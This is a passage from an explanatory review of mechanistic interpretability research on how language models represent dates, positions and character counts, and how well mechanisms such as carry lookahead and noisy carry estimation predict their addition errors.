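| Weekdays, adding 1–7 | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours, adding 1–24 | 93% | 81% | 51% |

Each neuron's activity rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output moves the activation around the circle of that period. None of these periods is 7, 12 or 24. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons with period 5 add up to a position near that of 22 on the period-5 circle, and the neurons with periods 2, 10 and 20 do the same on their own circles. Switching off only the two neurons with period 2 moved probability from the right answer to the numbers next to it, which have the wrong parity.

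These neurons may also carry out the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not locate in GPT-J. Each gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the number of hours to add. For instance, one neuron's gate is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and its other weighted sum is active when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. In plain addition problems, both weighted sums in every neuron respond to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues show that the neurons' outputs combine to point at the right answer, but they do not show that the outputs follow the Clock's trigonometric formula.

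The researchers also tried to steer the model with these circles, with less clear results. They trained probes for the circles on plain sums alone, then used the probes to change the sum in a date question. In "four months after March", changing 7 to 6 should turn July into June. On average, this worked for months, weekdays and hours, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. Even then, success varied by question, and steering mostly failed on "three months after January". The researchers take this to mean that the circles at layer 18 may not fully determine what later layers do. Goodfire, where several of them work, describes the account as "compelling, but incomplete".

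The evidence is also weaker for weekdays. January is month 1, but Monday has no equally settled number. When the researchers patched weekday questions into sums, the results fitted if Monday counted as 5. In the steering experiment, the results fitted best if Saturday counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues are confident that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays, but don't claim to know how it numbers the days.

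### Errors when the calendar wraps round

For additions of up to one full cycle, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions correctly. Most of the errors came from questions whose answer lies past the end of the cycle, such as two months after December. The pattern is clearer when the additions go up to two full cycles, grouped here by the size of the sum before any wrapping:

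| Task | Sum within one cycle | One to two cycles | Two to three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68% | 31% |
| Weekdays (Monday as 1) | 95% | 88% | 25% |
| Hours | 100% | 81% | 18% |

Rotation around a circle would not produce this gap, because adding four months is the same turn from November as from January, and passing December makes no difference. If the model instead adds 11 and 4, it needs an extra step to convert month 15 to March.

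Many of the errors appear to arise in that extra step. Feucht and colleagues took month questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", and patched them into plain sums. In 63% of these tests, the model wrote the correct sum (30 in this example), so it had added correctly and then chosen the wrong month. The other 37% were not necessarily addition errors, because the same patch also fails on many questions that the model gets right. The researchers did not work out how Llama converts the sum into a month, so no one yet knows why the conversion fails.

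The wording of a question can affect accuracy as much as wrapping does. With additions of up to one year, accuracy on months was 81% for the standard question, 51% for one about a birthday and 19% for one about when a pregnant woman will give birth. Some of this drop may have occurred because the model continued some sentences with something other than a month. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on every wording tested, so these neurons contribute to all of them. Wording may also help explain why Engels and colleagues, who phrased their questions differently, measured 99% on months and 59% on weekdays in the closely related Llama 3 8B. They also compared the scores of valid answers only.

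Feucht and colleagues tested only one model, and only on questions that require counting forwards. Counting back from July or finding the gap between two dates might work differently.

### Is the weekday circle continuous?

Points between two days on a model's weekday circle might have a meaning, whether or not the model calculates with the circle. A point between Monday and Tuesday could represent late Monday, or uncertainty about which day it is. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral 7B, "very early on Tuesday" shifts the activation slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" shifts it towards Wednesday, as we would expect if the circle represents time continuously.

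Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made a broader case for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of 32. When they moved the activation along a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, the probability shifted steadily from one day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and the outputs differed more from those the model normally produces.

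Differences between the model's output probabilities also correlated more strongly with distances along the curve (0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months) than with straight-line distances (0.89 and 0.53). Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the geometry is "not merely incidental" and shapes the model's behaviour.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, fitted the same kind of curve but moved the activation at the weekday token in layer 2. Equal steps along the curve had unequal effects, because the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Small movements along the curve had 3.7 times as much effect on layer 28 between days as at the days themselves in Llama 3.1 8B, and 6.7 times as much in Mistral 7B. In GPT-2 XL, the ratio was only 1.3.

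Similar low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from each day, which explains the "spokes" in the title. Averaging over all directions of movement made the contrast much smaller in Llama, at 1.12, and eliminated it in GPT-2 XL. Excluding weekday names from the output also weakened the contrast but did not eliminate it.

They then looked for anything that might occupy the space between the days in Llama:

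- **Time of day.** In sentences that gave a time and a weekday, the time moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by about a minute at most. An equally large movement in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.
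- **Uncertainty.** In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle along one day's spoke. It did not move it round towards the other day.
- **Other content.** In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered. The researchers replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and found that the surrounding text moved all seven days together. After they subtracted this shared movement, seven separate clusters remained, with little between them.

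The two groups' measurements don't conflict. Gupta and colleagues repeated their test on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. The probabilities changed in steps when they moved the weekday token's activation at layer 2, but smoothly when they moved the answer token's activation at layer 28. Layer 28 is close to the output, so a small change there affects the probabilities fairly directly. After a change at layer 2, many later layers can pull the activation back towards the nearest day. Wurgaft and colleagues' smooth transitions therefore show how late activations map to answers, and they were measured ten layers after the MLP in which Feucht and colleagues located the addition.

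The evidence favours the view that Llama represents weekdays as seven separate states arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity isn't a proven sign of a discrete state, and that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. They haven't tested quantities that vary continuously, such as colour.

### Circles from the statistics of text

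A circle can form without any arithmetic. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found a circle of months in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. These embeddings are fixed lists of numbers, one list per word. A simple program learns them from how often words appear near each other, without ever answering a question about dates.

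The explanation starts with a table of how much more often two months appear together than chance would predict. Karkada and colleagues found that this depends almost entirely on the gap between the months, so March and April are about as closely associated as September and October. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place, and the basic patterns in any table of this kind are sine and cosine waves. Word embeddings store the strongest patterns, so month *m* receives approximately these coordinates:

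[*a*₁ cos(2π*m*/12), *a*₁ sin(2π*m*/12), *a*₂ cos(2π*m*/6), *a*₂ sin(2π*m*/6), …]

The first pair is a circle with a period of 12 months, and the second has a period of 6. The sizes *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on depend on how quickly the association fades as the gap grows. If the association fell by 63% for every three months of separation (an invented rate), *a*₁ would be about 1.7 times *a*₂. The 12-month circle is the largest, so it stands out most in a plot.

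The circle remained even when the researchers deleted every entry that paired two months from the table. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski", which appears more often near December than near August, and "beach", which does the opposite. These words place the months in order without any direct link between them, and a handful of strongly seasonal ones was enough to recover the circle. A later paper, *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026), extends the argument to other symmetries, deriving the month circle as one case and a circle of musical chords as another.

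Karkada and colleagues also found the predicted shapes in large language models. They believe that models use this geometry, and Llama does read the starting month from its circle. But their result is enough to explain the circle, which would be there whether the model calculated by moving around it, converted the month to a number or, like GPT-2, could hardly answer date questions at all.

So an auditor can't identify the algorithm just by finding a circle. An auditor who assumed that Llama rotates along its month circle would expect it to calculate a payment date four months after November as reliably as one four months after January. A test set limited to questions that stay within the calendar year would seem to confirm this, because Llama 3.1 8B gets all of them right. Comparing those with questions that cross the year end would expose the weakness without access to the model's activations.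 Finding the cause required the patching experiments, which showed that the model often has the right sum and then names the wrong month.

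## How do models represent positions and line lengths?

A language model needs information about where each token is in the text, and it often represents this with circles too. Designers build some of these circles in as fixed formulas, and others develop during training. A built-in circle isn't evidence of what the model has learned, so anyone who finds a circle needs to check where it came from.

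### Circles that designers build in

Attention compares tokens by their content, so a transformer needs extra information to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, added a *sinusoidal position encoding* to each token's embedding. For a token at position *p*, each pair of entries in the encoding is

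sin(*p*/*s*ᵢ), cos(*p*/*s*ᵢ), where *s*ᵢ = 10000^(2*i*/*d*)

Here *d* is the number of entries, and *i* counts the pairs from zero. With 512 entries, the encoding has 256 circles, whose periods range from about 6.3 tokens to about 60,000. Moving three tokens along, for example, rotates the point on each circle by an angle that depends on the circle but not on the starting position. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make it easy for the model to attend to the token three places back. They got nearly identical results with learned position embeddings.

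Many newer models use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE). Chen, Yue and colleagues call RoPE a core component of modern transformers in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026). In its 2021 explanation, *Rotary Embeddings*, EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-J and Pythia, credits Jianlin Su with developing the method.

RoPE works inside the attention heads. Each head turns a token's activation into a *query* and a *key*. It multiplies the matching entries of one token's query and another token's key and adds up the results. The higher this score, the more information the first token takes from the second. RoPE splits every query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point (*x*, *y*), and rotates the point by an angle θ for each token of position. At position *m*, the point becomes

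(*x* cos *m*θ − *y* sin *m*θ, *x* sin *m*θ + *y* cos *m*θ)

Suppose the query's point starts at angle α and the key's at angle β. At positions *m* and *n*, their angles become α + *m*θ and β + *n*θ. Their score is the product of their lengths and cos(α − β + (*m* − *n*)θ), so it depends on the positions only through their difference, *m* − *n*.

For example, let the query and the key both start at (1, 0), and let θ be 30°:

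| Query position | Key position | Query after rotation | Key after rotation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | (−0.87, −0.50) | (−0.87, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| 107 | 105 | (0.87, −0.50) | (0.00, −1.00) | 0.50 |
| 8 | 5 | (−0.50, −0.87) | (−0.87, 0.50) | 0.00 |

Moving both tokens 100 places moves both points but leaves the score unchanged. Moving only one of them changes the score.

Each pair of entries has its own θ, so the pairs respond to distance at different scales, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates. The usual formula gives roughly the same range of periods as the sinusoidal encoding. RoPE changes only queries and keys and adds nothing to the residual stream, so it can't directly account for the number circles that researchers have found there.

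### The helix in GPT-2

GPT-2's position embeddings are learned in training. The smallest version has 768 learned numbers for each of its 1,024 possible positions, and it adds the list for a token's position to the token's embedding. Adam Yedidia's blog post *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* showed that the position embeddings form a helix in three dimensions, which account for about 90% of their variation, although a single entry could have held the position as a simple count.

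Yedidia acknowledges that others had already noticed parts of this pattern. A Reddit user had pointed out that many individual entries look like sine waves when plotted against position, and Lukas Finnveden had noticed that the similarity between positions rises and falls periodically. Yedidia examined nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford, and found a clear helix in all except GPT-2-XL, the largest.

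Yedidia couldn't explain why training favours a helix. One possible reason is that transformers rescale activations before each layer, which would remove much of the information in an embedding vector's length, and a straight line would need very different lengths for early and late positions. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position embeddings vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, and suggests that this helps the model cope with the rescaling. These posts describe the shape of the embeddings but don't show how GPT-2 uses them.

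### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Both RoPE and GPT-2's helix represent position in tokens, but some tasks depend on position in characters, and tokens vary in length. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text has to detect when a line is full. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They broke ordinary prose into lines, with maximum widths ranging from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted newline characters in the right places with high probability at every width they tried.

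In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the likely next word is "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop. It doesn't fit, so Claude should start a new line. To work this out, the model has to do four things:

1. Count the characters in the current line.
2. Infer the maximum width from earlier lines.
3. Work out how many characters remain.
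4. Compare this with the length of the next word.

The count begins with the token embeddings, which carry information about each token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. Gurnee and colleagues measured that these heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do. Each head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the newline indicates roughly how many tokens the line has, and the head in effect multiplies this number by an average token length of about four characters. It then adjusts the estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

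Each head covers a different part of the line, so the model has to combine several. The outputs of five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and using 11 heads from the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve in six dimensions, which held 95% of the variation, and the curve looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. A linear probe on the early activations still predicted the count well, with an R² of 0.985.

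The researchers give two reasons for the curve. One is resolution, which is also a problem when integers are placed along a line. Spreading 150 counts along a line would require very large activations, and rescaling would squeeze the counts back together. Giving each count its own dimension would keep them apart but use up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise between the two. To check this, they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a similar rippled curve.

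The ripples also connect the curve to Fourier features. Suppose each count's representation should resemble those of neighbouring counts and be unrelated to the rest. With only a few dimensions, the best approximation keeps the strongest sine and cosine waves and drops the others. In Claude, such waves explained at most 10% less of the curve's variation than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variation possible.

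This representation only partly resembles the helix for integers. Gurnee and colleagues report no short-period circles like those that encode an integer's last digit, and probes for the exact count in the early layers were typically off by about five characters.

The other reason is that a model can rotate a curve but not a straight line, and Claude uses rotation to detect the end of a line of text.

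### Sensing the end of the line

Claude stores the width of each line on a similar curve, at the newline token that ends the line. Attention heads that the researchers call *boundary heads* then compare the current count with this width.

In a simplified version with a single circle, each character takes up 2°, so a count of *i* sits at 2*i* degrees and a width of *k* at 2*k* degrees. If a head rotates the count forward by 10° before comparing the two, its score is cos(2(*k* − *i*) − 10), with the angle in degrees. The score is highest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. RoPE uses the same principle, but here training produced the rotation and the distance is in characters. If counts and widths were encoded along a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would grow steadily without peaking near the end of the line of text.

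The weights of a real boundary head show this kind of rotation. Before the head transforms them, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In the head's queries and keys, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost none of this structure.

One head isn't enough to tell every distance apart. In the single-circle example, the score is the same with no characters remaining as with ten. Claude's boundary heads have a similar problem, and one of them gives nearly the same output for five characters remaining as for 17. The model therefore combines several heads that turn the count by different amounts. Their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions on which each distance has a different position.

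### Does the next word fit?

Late in the network, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions. The model can then add the two, and a single flat boundary separates the cases where the token fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, it ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some errors occur because Claude mispredicts the next word.

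Claude also has features that are active only when the likely next word is too long to fit on the line, and these raise the probability of a newline. Other features lower that probability when the word just fits.

To test whether the model uses the character count, the researchers first removed the directions that represent the count from one early layer. This made predictions much worse where the next token was a newline and had little effect elsewhere. They then took the "aluminum" example and replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether Claude broke the line. Editing the two dimensions for characters remaining also did.

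This is stronger evidence than a probe or a plot could provide, but Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how Claude gets a single line width from several earlier lines, or how it handles documents whose line width changes and words that span several tokens.

### Inputs that mislead the count

The counting heads rely on finding the previous newline, so another marker might disrupt the count. In git diffs, which list changes to a program's code, some of these heads also attend to "@@", the string that marks the start of a section. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length. The heads then attended to both "@@" and the newline, and Claude no longer predicted the line break correctly.

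They then tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Claude originally gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most strings lowered this moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these come from code or separate items, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to affect the prediction more.

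The error also appeared when the researchers asked Claude directly which of two lines was shorter. Inserting "@@" into the longer line could make Claude choose it, apparently because Claude measured that line from the "@@" instead of from the start.

### Do open models count characters too?

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from the company T-Tech, repeated part of this work on open models. The researchers broke 1,000 web documents into lines of at most 150 characters. They measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged, and how well a linear probe could read the character count.

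| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best R² of a probe for the count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160M | 36% | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410M | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 0.87 |

The two Pythia models have almost the same probe score, but the larger one is right nearly twice as often. A readable count is therefore not enough, because the model also has to compare it with the line width and the length of the next word. Model size doesn't explain all the differences either, since GPT-2-XL is more than three times as large as Pythia-410M but predicted only 20% of newlines. T-Tech suspects that the training data matters more.

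In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, the average activations completed a circle about every 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. But T-Tech tested only that width, so the match may reflect the range of counts in the data. T-Tech also made no interventions, so the results don't show that these models use the curve as Claude does.

### Fixed-width records, code and lists

When a model wraps prose, small errors in its character count often don't matter. If its estimate of the remaining space is off by two characters, it makes a mistake only when the next word's length is within about two characters of the space left. Small errors matter more in fixed-width records. If a program reads an amount from columns 21 to 30, one missing space earlier in the line shifts every later field and can change the amount.

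Claude's output may be off by less than the five-character error in its early layers, because the count becomes sharper in later layers and the boundary heads add precision near the end of the line. But this extra precision helps detect the end of a line, and a fixed-width record may need exact positions in the middle. Neither Gurnee and colleagues nor T-Tech tested fixed-width records, code layout or counting list items.

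Claude could miscount more often in code than in prose because the strings that disrupted its count are common in code. But the researchers inserted those strings into prose, and Claude may handle them better in code. In a real diff, restarting the count at "@@" may even be correct.

The closest evidence on columns and lists comes from tables. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Claude that track the row or column number in plain-text tables, and in larger tables the representations of these numbers lie on rippled curves like the one for character counts. They didn't report changing these activations to see whether Claude's output changed too, so the curves alone don't show that Claude can count a long list reliably.

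For work of this kind, a short script can count the characters, columns or items in the output exactly, without access to the model's activations, so knowing the mechanism is more useful for choosing test cases. An auditor could compare otherwise identical records with and without strings such as "||" and "@@", vary the line width within a document, and include values that only just fit their fields.

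## Can the mechanism predict which sums a model will get wrong?

An account of how a model adds would help an auditor most if it identified risky sums before anyone checked the answers. Researchers have made such predictions, and they have also done something much easier, which is to collect wrong answers first and then find a mechanism that fits them. Their most successful predictions concern carries in models that write an answer over several tokens, but the models still get most of the sums flagged as risky right.

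### Errors of ten in GPT-J

When GPT-J adds two numbers below 100, it is wrong 19.5% of the time. More than half of its wrong answers are numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these are usually off by exactly 10. Of these, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high.

A missed carry is an obvious possible cause of errors of −10, because adding 47 and 25 without carrying gives 62 instead of 72. If missed carries caused these errors, the units digits in those sums would add up to 10 or more, as they do in only 45% of random pairs. Using a chi-squared test, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among errors of −10 than among other errors. The test can't rule out occasional missed carries, but the difference should have been large if they were the main cause.

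They then looked at how GPT-J turns the helix for the sum into a score for each possible answer from 0 to 198. These scores rise and fall in waves, and the strongest wave most often has a period of 10, so answers 10 above or below the right one also score highly. The simple four-circle readout for 6 + 8 had the same weakness.

A second pattern is that a straight line fitted through the scores almost always slopes downwards, which biases GPT-J slightly towards smaller numbers. This could explain why its answers are more often too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the bias also explains why most of its mistakes involve larger numbers.

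All of this explains errors the researchers had already seen. They don't report removing the bias or the period-10 wave to see whether the errors changed. Their account also explains the size of the errors better than it predicts which sums will go wrong. Apart from the advice to distrust larger numbers, it gives no reason to expect 44 + 31 to fail and 43 + 32 to succeed.

### Carries that pass through several columns

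Carries cause trouble in addition much as the end of the year does in date questions, and researchers have predicted in advance which sums a model will get wrong. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, one digit at a time, so it has to account for a carry before it reaches the digits that produce the carry.

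Quirke and Barez first divided addition into the subtasks that any method must perform. The hardest is a cascade, in which a carry passes through columns whose digits sum to 9. They then measured the network's loss on sums with cascades separately. The network handled short cascades such as 45 + 55 = 100 but was unreliable on longer ones such as 445 + 555 = 1000. Quirke and Barez say they predicted this failure by analysis and then confirmed it by experiment.

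The network fails because its three attention heads cover too few columns. To write a digit, they collect the pair of digits in that column and the pairs in the next two columns to the right. For the first digit of 1000, the heads collect 0 + 0, 4 + 5 and 4 + 5, but the carry starts one column further right, in 5 + 5. Quirke and Barez think the MLP combines these pairs using a memorised table, not rotation on circles, but they didn't test this.

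Random tests would rarely reveal the problem. Two neighbouring columns both sum to 9 in about 1 in 100 random cases, and a carry reaches them from the right in a little less than half of those. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes an algorithm that handles cascades of any length. It classifies each column as certain to carry, certain not to carry, or, if the digits sum to 9, undecided. It then resolves the undecided columns before writing the first digit of the answer.

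*The Lookahead Limitation* applies a similar idea to Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which also write one digit at a time. Because probes mostly failed to find the units digit while these models wrote the hundreds digit, the paper proposes that the models look ahead by only one column. This is enough for 147 + 293, because 4 + 9 produces a carry whatever the units are. But in 147 + 255 the tens digits sum to 9, so the hundreds digit is 4 if the units produce a carry and 3 if they don't, and a model that ignores the units can't reliably get it right.

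To test this rule, the researchers wrote five sets of 100 sums and measured how often each model got the first digit right:

| Type of sum | Example | Is one column enough? | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 9, with a carry from the units | 246 + 155 | No | 77% | 81% |
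| Tens sum to 9, without a carry | 256 + 142 | No | 71% | 86% |

The rule correctly identifies the difficult sums, but the models do better on them than random guessing. They must have some information about the units, or some other way to choose between the two digits.

The paper also uses the rule to predict overall accuracy on the first digit. Two digits can have 19 different totals, from 0 to 18, and the rule gives the right answer for all of them except 9, where it leaves a 50% chance of being right. The predicted accuracy is therefore (18 + 0.5)/19, or 97.4%. The models' actual accuracy was 94.6–98.0%, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included a worked example. The match is less impressive because the prediction treats all 19 totals as equally likely. A total of 9 is the most common, at 10% of random digit pairs, so guessing in these cases would give an overall accuracy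 of only 95%.

The rule is a good way for an auditor to choose test cases. About one random sum in ten has tens digits that add up to 9, and nearly all the first-digit errors fall in this group. The rule is less useful for warning that a particular answer may be wrong, since both models get most of the group right.

The next column is less informative about the carry when a sum has more numbers. With four numbers, the ones column can carry as much as 3, so if the tens digits sum to 28, the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. Accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts, although the models did worse than predicted with eight or more numbers.

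The rule also correctly predicted where Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits per token, would lose accuracy. Llama had no difficulty with the three-digit sums in the table, because it produces the whole answer at once. In six-digit sums, it has to write the first three digits before the last three, so the same weakness should appear at the boundary between them. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry starts in the tens and passes through the hundreds, where 3 and 6 sum to 9, into the thousands. Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on sums like this, but not on sums where the carry started in the hundreds.

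### The noisy quantization model

Wen and colleagues replace this yes-or-no rule with a graded risk. They start from the *carry potential*, written Φ, which is the value of everything to the right of a column:

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, *r*₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The whole-number part of Φ is the carry. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

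In their *noisy quantization model*, the language model does not calculate the carry exactly:

1. It estimates the carry potential as Φ + ε, where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. It rounds this estimate down to a whole number and uses the result as the carry.

The carry is wrong if the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. Let δ be the fractional part of Φ, and let Q(*z*) be the probability that a normal variable lies more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The estimate falls below the correct whole number with probability Q(δ/σ), and it reaches the next one with probability Q((1 − δ)/σ). The total risk is

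P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

With σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives Q(1) + Q(19), or about 16%, nearly all of it from the first term. With δ = 0.5, both terms are Q(10), and the risk is about 10⁻²³. Errors should therefore cluster in sums where the digits to the right nearly produce a different carry.

Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token, with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so that one error couldn't cause the next. Off-by-one errors were most common when Φ was near a whole number and least common when it was about halfway between two. The formula fitted the error rates best with σ at about 0.05, explaining 80% of their variation (R² = 0.80).

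One of the paper's examples shows an error of this kind. In 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401, the last six digits of the three numbers add up to 899,060, so the carry potential for the millions column is 0.899 and the correct carry is 0. The model wrote 9 instead of 8 in that column, as if the carry were 1. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives this error a probability of about 2%.

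The estimated noise grows with the number of addends, to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. The formula then gives these risks:

| Fractional part of Φ | Three addends (σ = 0.05) | Four addends (σ = 0.12) | Five addends (σ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| 0.10 | 2% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.50 | Almost 0 | 0.003% | 5% |

With five addends, no value of Φ is safe.

This is partly a prediction and partly a fit. Under the model, errors should peak near whole numbers, but Wen and colleagues estimated σ from the same errors that the curve describes. They found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B (σ about 0.05) and Gemma 3 4B (about 0.07), again estimating σ separately for each model, though the fits were somewhat weaker (R² of at least 0.70).

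An intervention also supports this account. Wen and colleagues pushed Qwen3-4B's final activations along the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2. In two of four example sums, Φ was near the boundary at 2 (1.96 and 2.00), and pushes of about 0.1 and 0.3 changed the output. In the other two, Φ was further away (1.62 and 2.36), and changing the output took pushes of about 0.5.

The formula doesn't fit every column. At the units column, Φ is always zero, so the formula gives a 50% risk even though no carry can reach that column. Wen and colleagues report that the first and last columns don't follow the general pattern. The formula also seems to underestimate the number of errors. If the fractional parts of Φ are evenly spread, σ = 0.05 implies that about 4% of carries are wrong, so Qwen3-4B should get roughly two-thirds of these sums completely right. In another of the paper's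 tests, on the same kind of sums, it got 28% right.

For sums of two numbers, the noise model and the lookahead rule predict largely the same difficult cases, because Φ is close to 1 whenever the next column sums to 9. Within that group, their predictions can differ. The lookahead rule gives 140 + 250 and 147 + 252 the same risk at the hundreds digit. The carry potentials of these sums are 0.90 and 0.99, so with σ = 0.05 the noise model gives risks of 2% and 42%. Testing pairs like this would help decide between the two models.

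The source of the noise is also uncertain. Wen and colleagues suspect that one cause is attention spread too thinly over long inputs. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes imprecise attention as the main cause of errors in tasks with many similar tokens. It derives its own formula for the error rate, which agrees with the observed rate in several tasks, including some where the prompt supplies the algorithm.

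The noise model does not require a circular encoding. At Qwen3-4B's final layer, the digits 0 to 9 lie in a row with 0 and 9 far apart, whereas on a circle they would be neighbours. Wen and colleagues think this arrangement explains why Qwen3-4B seldom confuses 9 with 0 and why 93% of its errors were off by one at the digit position they examined most closely.

### Errors of ten and errors of one

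GPT-J's wrong answers are usually off by ten, while Qwen's wrong digits are usually off by one. These can be the same error, since writing 62 instead of 72 makes the tens digit wrong by one. The real difference is that carries seem to matter for Qwen but not for GPT-J. Tokenization could explain this.

GPT-J produces the whole answer as one token. If its small circles correctly give the last digit of 75, the main alternatives are 65 and 85. If the model underestimates the sum's size by 6, its estimate of 69 is closer to 65 than to 75. The same underestimate would turn 70 into 60. The error doesn't depend on the units digits, so it needn't involve carries.

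A model that writes one digit at a time has to choose the tens digit before the ones digit. An estimate that is slightly too low still gives a 7 if the answer is 75, but gives a 6 if the answer is 70. The risk of getting a digit wrong therefore depends on the digits to its right, as the noise model implies. Llama 3 8B's carry errors also fit this explanation, because they appeared at the boundaries between three-digit tokens.

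In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found related patterns in several leading models of 2025. They asked each model to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and to write only the answer. Two types of error explained 92.4% of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5.

The first type, a *close carry* error, occurs when a column's total, including any carry into it, is 9 or 10 and the model wrongly decides whether to carry. For two numbers, these are exactly the cases where the carry potential of the next column to the left is within 0.1 of 1. Bie and colleagues found that a simple formula describes these errors well. If each close carry fails independently with probability *p*, a sum with *n* close carries is correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a sum with 20 close carries is correct 82% of the time.

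The second type is *misalignment*, in which the model adds the numbers as if one were shifted sideways. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three digits, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one. Bie and colleagues attribute this to the number of digits in each model's tokens. GPT-5, whose tokenizer groups digits in threes, was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three.

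Bie and colleagues identified these patterns from the models' answers without examining their activations. Comparing GPT-J with Qwen3-4B also doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization, because the models differ in age and training, and the researchers gave them very different sums. Tokenization is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference.

### Multiplication errors follow another pattern

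Long multiplication ends with an addition, so the noise model might work there too. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested it on five small models with 16,991 multiplication problems. They calculated the carry potential from the column totals in long multiplication. These totals can be much larger than those in addition, and the carry potential reaches 17 in 99 × 99.

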